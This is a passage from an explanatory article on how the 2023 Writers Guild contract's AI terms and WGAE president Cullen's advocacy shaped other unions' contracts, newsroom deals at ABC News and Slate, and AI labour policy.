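Cullen presented the writers as a model for other workers in a June 2023 interview on WNYC, before the writers had won any contract terms. She said that about 11% of American workers belonged to unions and that her "greatest hope" was for the number to grow. She hoped people watching the strike would say "Hey, that's my fight too" and start to demand "those same protections for their own workplace". Lehrer had just asked her about a Supreme Court ruling on strikes, so she probably meant union protections in general. She had told him earlier that the writers' fight over AI mattered to "the whole industry", because studios could use the technology to replace voice actors and many others.

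A caller from Albuquerque told Cullen that pickets had shut down the show he worked on and put 300 people out of work. He asked whether the writers would ever strike in support of IATSE, the union of stagehands and film crews. Cullen said the guild had always stood with IATSE and she hoped the guild could "set a pattern for you", but she did not promise a strike. In Hollywood bargaining, a pattern is a set of terms that the studios agree on with one union and then offer to the next. A pattern can also work against a union, and Cullen accused the studios of stonewalling the writers while trying to set one with the directors and actors.

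In October, after members ratified the contract, she told Rutgers that she hoped other entertainment unions would "take these wins and run with it in their own contracts". She was replying to a remark that the guild had won most of its demands, and she had just been talking about streaming residuals. She meant the wins in the whole contract, not only those on AI.

### A summit, a letter and a roundtable

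In January 2024 Cullen joined other union leaders in Las Vegas for the Labor Innovation and Technology Summit, which the actors' union SAG-AFTRA hosted with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. According to SAG-AFTRA (2024), the summit was meant to help unions develop strategies on new technology, and 11 other unions sponsored it, including unions of teachers, nurses and pilots. SAG-AFTRA lists Cullen on a panel about the lessons of the 2023 strikes, with Meredith Stiehm of WGAW and the leaders of the actors' union, IATSE and the Hollywood Teamsters, who drive for film productions. TVNewsCheck's *IATSE President Matthew Loeb Says Guild Is Willing To Strike If Needed* quotes Stiehm and two of the other leaders, but not Cullen.

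Her clearest statement on AI as president came two months later. On 28 March 2024, WGAE, WGAW and two unions that represent journalists and broadcast workers wrote to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was preparing a plan for AI legislation. As Writers Guild of America East's *Unions Call on Congress to Ensure Journalists, Film and TV Writers* (2024) sets out, they asked Congress to:

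- ensure that AI does not replace journalists and creative workers, or replicate their work without consent or fair compensation, "whether or not they own the copyrights";
- guard against the use of AI to surveil workers and what they produce;
- protect professional voice, likeness, performance and writing;
- write into law the right to bargain collectively over AI at work.

The first request went well beyond the 2023 contract, which does not stop a studio from replacing writers or training AI on their scripts. The last request would have dealt with an obstacle the writers had faced when the studios refused to bargain over AI. Brookings explains that the studios were within their rights because federal labor law treats technology as a matter of "managerial prerogative".

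In a statement released with the letter, Cullen urged the Senate to protect writers in film, television, news, podcasts and online media from "the existential threat of AI". She called for "strong legal guardrails" to stop companies from abusing AI at writers' expense. Her statement did not mention the 2023 contract or go through the four requests, which are the unions' joint position.

The following month, Cullen attended a White House roundtable on AI and workers' rights. The WGAE's AI guide records that she took part with the guild's communications and policy director, acting labor secretary Julie Su, and the leading AI companies, but it does not report what Cullen said. A release by the Communications Workers of America (CWA, 2024) describes what appears to be the same event, on 30 April, but reports only the remarks of CWA's representative, who argued that employers should consult workers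 early.

About two weeks later, the Department of Labor (2024) issued nonbinding principles for employers that included "meaningful worker engagement" in the design and use of AI. That matched what CWA had asked for, but the department was already working on the principles under an executive order.

### Terms for journalists

WGAE had a more direct way to spread the idea, because it also represents journalists, whom the MBA does not cover. On 30 October 2023, three weeks after film and television writers ratified their contract, the union published a petition signed by more than 1,000 members. Most of the signers whose employers it listed worked in news, online media or podcasts, but Cullen and other screenwriters signed too. According to Writers Guild of America East's *1000+ WGAE Members Demand AI Protections for Journalists* (2023), the petition called on media companies to consult workers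 before introducing AI tools, to negotiate over AI immediately instead of waiting for the next contract, and to promise publicly never to replace a human worker with an AI tool.

The screenwriters had not won any promise like the last one. Their pay and credit rules would do little for a salaried reporter, who earns the same for fixing a chatbot's article as for writing one. Reporters are more likely to worry about losing their jobs, or about a machine's mistakes appearing under their names.

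WGAE's later contracts reflect that difference. In January 2025, its 150 members at ABC News ratified one that the union's announcement, *WGA East Members at ABC News Ratify New Contract* (2025), called "precedent setting". The announcement says that ABC "will not lay off any current staff employees", but Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights, journalists at ABC* explains that this covers only layoffs due to generative AI. Temporary staff are entitled only to three weeks' notice before they lose shifts to AI, according to TheWrap's *ABC News Writers Ratify WGA East Contract That Includes AI Protections*.

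The 55 union members at the online magazine Slate ratified their contract a year later, after Cullen had left office. Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East Members at Slate Unanimously Ratify Third Union Contract* (2026) describes the contract's AI article. The table compares the main terms of both newsroom contracts, as the union summarized them, with those of the MBA.

| | Screenwriters (2023) | ABC News (2025) | Slate (2026) |
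|---|---|---|---|
| Required use of AI | Company cannot require a writer to write with AI | Company may require it after at least three weeks' notice | Company must give notice of editorial AI tools; staff may contest AI-related requests |
| Job losses | No rule | No layoffs of current staff because of generative AI | Three more weeks of severance and another month of health coverage |
| Credit | AI text cannot reduce a writer's credit | None announced | Staff may remove their byline |
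| Talks with the union | Meetings twice a year on request | Meetings twice a year, plus bargaining over the impact of new systems | Union has a say in a public AI policy |

ABC's staff have better protection against layoffs than screenwriters do, but they have given up the right to refuse AI. Slate's staff can keep their names off work that they think AI has compromised, but the company can still cut their jobs if it pays the extra severance. The twice-yearly meetings at ABC appear to come directly from the MBA, since the same union negotiated both. The other terms follow the MBA's general approach of letting the employer use AI under certain conditions, but they share little of its wording.

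WGAE has since reused the newsroom terms. TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails* reports that 60 staff at CBS News' streaming service won notice of new AI systems, bargaining over their impact, and the right to withhold bylines.

### The case outsiders made

Several people outside the guilds also presented the writers' deal as an example. In a White House statement on the tentative agreement, President Biden mentioned its "assurances related to artificial intelligence" and called it a testament to collective bargaining. He then urged all employers to give workers a fair share of the value they create, a much broader point than recommending the AI terms. August said that when he spoke to the FTC in October 2023, its chair, Lina Khan, and two other commissioners singled out the guild's AI protections. Tom Davenport, who teaches information technology at Babson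 College, told Coyle he hoped the deal would be "a model for a lot of other content-creation industries" because it would keep humans working alongside AI.

Coyle also quoted a critic, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who wrote that banning productive tools would lead to stagnation. This is a poor objection to the writers' contract, which bans very little. It is a better objection to the journalists' petition, since an employer that promised never to replace a worker with AI would have to forgo some savings.

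Brookings made the fullest argument in April 2024. Its researcher interviewed six screenwriters between November 2023 and January 2024 and concluded that their contract was both a precedent and a "blueprint". If an employer refuses to discuss AI, another union can point out that the Hollywood studios eventually discussed it. The researcher also recommended that other unions follow the writers in regulating AI rather than banning it, and in acting before employers depend on it. Employers could benefit too, the researcher argued, because workers who know they will not lose pay or credit to AI are freer to experiment with it.

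One group of employers' agreement to bargain may persuade other employers to do the same, but it does not oblige them to. The interviews, all with writers, took place within months of the strike. They are good evidence of what writers feared and hoped for, but they came too early to show whether other unions could win similar terms.

### What other unions took from it

The best evidence that the terms influenced other unions comes from their leaders. At the Las Vegas panel, IATSE's president, Matthew Loeb, said the guilds' fights had "paved the way for us" and that his union would study the existing deals to see what it could use. Cullen had said on WNYC that she hoped for this. But Loeb also told an audience that if AI made his members' work more efficient, they should get "some of the spoils", as The Desk (2024) reported. Screenwriters did not ask for a share of AI money until 2026, when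 they sought payment for AI training.

Tino Gagliardi, president of the musicians' union, also said the writers' and actors' victories had helped pave the way for his union's deal with the studios, which included guardrails on AI, according to Written By's *Union Town*. WGAW publishes the magazine, so it had a reason to print the compliment. Gagliardi was also talking about the whole deal, so his remark does not show that the musicians modeled their AI terms on the writers'.

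Actors seem to have taken up the issue of AI independently of the writers. In an interview published by CES, the technology trade show, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said his union had identified AI as a coming problem years before the 2023 talks. The actors also feared that studios would copy a performer's likeness without permission or replace background actors altogether, which Article 72 would have done little to prevent. *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that in 2026 the actors ratified a contract that their leaders say protects them against "synthetic actors", or performers generated by AI. The writers' settlement may have made it easier for the actors to get AI terms from the same studios, but those terms grew out of the actors' own concerns.

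The writers' contract did not settle the AI issue for animators. They ratified their own contract with the AMPTP in December 2024 even though some prominent members worried about its AI protections, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024).

Nieman Lab reported in 2024, before the ABC News deal, that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union within CWA, had won a contract at the publisher Ziff Davis that rules out layoffs and pay cuts because of generative AI. The Associated Press may use generative AI only with employees' direct involvement and oversight, and may not use AI to eliminate jobs, according to Speed Matters' *CWA Chief of Staff delivers AI recommendations to Global Union in Geneva*. These clauses are much closer to ABC's than to anything in the MBA. If WGAE's newsroom contracts had a model, it was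 at least as likely to be the NewsGuild's contracts as the screenwriters'.

### Why the terms are hard to copy

The writers had unusual power to stop work. Cullen told WNYC that two or three people on a picket line at two in the morning could shut down a shoot, because the Teamsters would not cross it. As a rule of thumb, she said, each lost day cost a studio $250,000. She said pickets had disrupted *Billions*, *Severance* and two other shows. The tactic depended on crew members giving up their pay, so the guild sometimes tried to limit their losses. At a shoot in Maplewood, New Jersey, Cullen and a shop steward arranged for IATSE members to clock in and get paid before the Teamsters arrived and refused to cross.

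The actors were also on strike from July, and Cullen had pointed out that a studio might manage for a while with finished scripts but "can't do it without actors". The writers were bargaining with nearly every major employer at once. Brookings puts the AMPTP's membership at more than 350 producers, so a studio that accepted the AI terms did not have to worry much about a rival that refused them. A union at a single newspaper or law firm cannot reassure its employer in this way.

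Copyright also gave studios their own reason to keep a person involved in writing a script. Brookings notes that employers in customer service, finance or law have much less reason to care who the author is.

The writers also had decades of rules on credit and payment to build on, including a higher minimum for original scripts. A freelance translator who is paid a proofreader's rate to correct a machine's translation has the same problem as the screenwriter in Cullen's example. But unless a contract sets a minimum for new translations, the translator has no higher fee to insist on.

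Even the power to strike may not last. The screenwriter Raphael Bob-Waksberg, who created *BoJack Horseman*, told Brookings that studios would choose writers over machines only until the machines were good enough, so writers had to use their leverage "before it's too late". Some employers have already considered using AI to get through a strike. According to Jacobin's *US Unions Take on Artificial Intelligence*, when graduate workers at Boston University walked out, a dean suggested that professors could use ChatGPT to give feedback or lead discussions. After an outcry, the university denied believing that AI could replace its teaching assistants.

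### Workers without a union

Brookings reports that 10% of American workers had union representation in 2023, including 6% in the private sector, and that the share was lower still in the three industries most exposed to AI. August told the FTC that most writers and artists in his own field have no union either. He thought the contract could guide lawmakers, for example with its rule that AI is not a writer, but that writers and artists without a union would need public policy to protect them.

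Brookings favored making unions easier to form and letting them bargain for a whole industry, as the writers do. It also pointed to Germany's works councils, through which elected employees influence how a company introduces technology. It admitted that these ideas would require new laws and cooperation from reluctant employers, and that some unions oppose them. Brookings expected faster progress in the states because federal labor reform had stalled in the Senate.

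Lindsay Dougherty of the Hollywood Teamsters complained at the Las Vegas panel that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill to regulate driverless trucks, though her union planned to try again. WGAE has endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, a federal bill that would regulate the algorithms employers use in hiring and promotion. The bill could help people who have no union, but it addresses discrimination, not the loss of work to AI.

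By April 2026, Congress had not given the unions what they asked Schumer for. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) described federal oversight of AI at work as lax. The White House was by then urging Congress to override state AI laws, a step union leaders opposed. That leaves unions with bargaining, which is slow when they have to deal with one employer at a time. WGAE's contracts at ABC News, Slate and CBS News' streaming service together cover about 265 people, while the MBA covers about 11,500.
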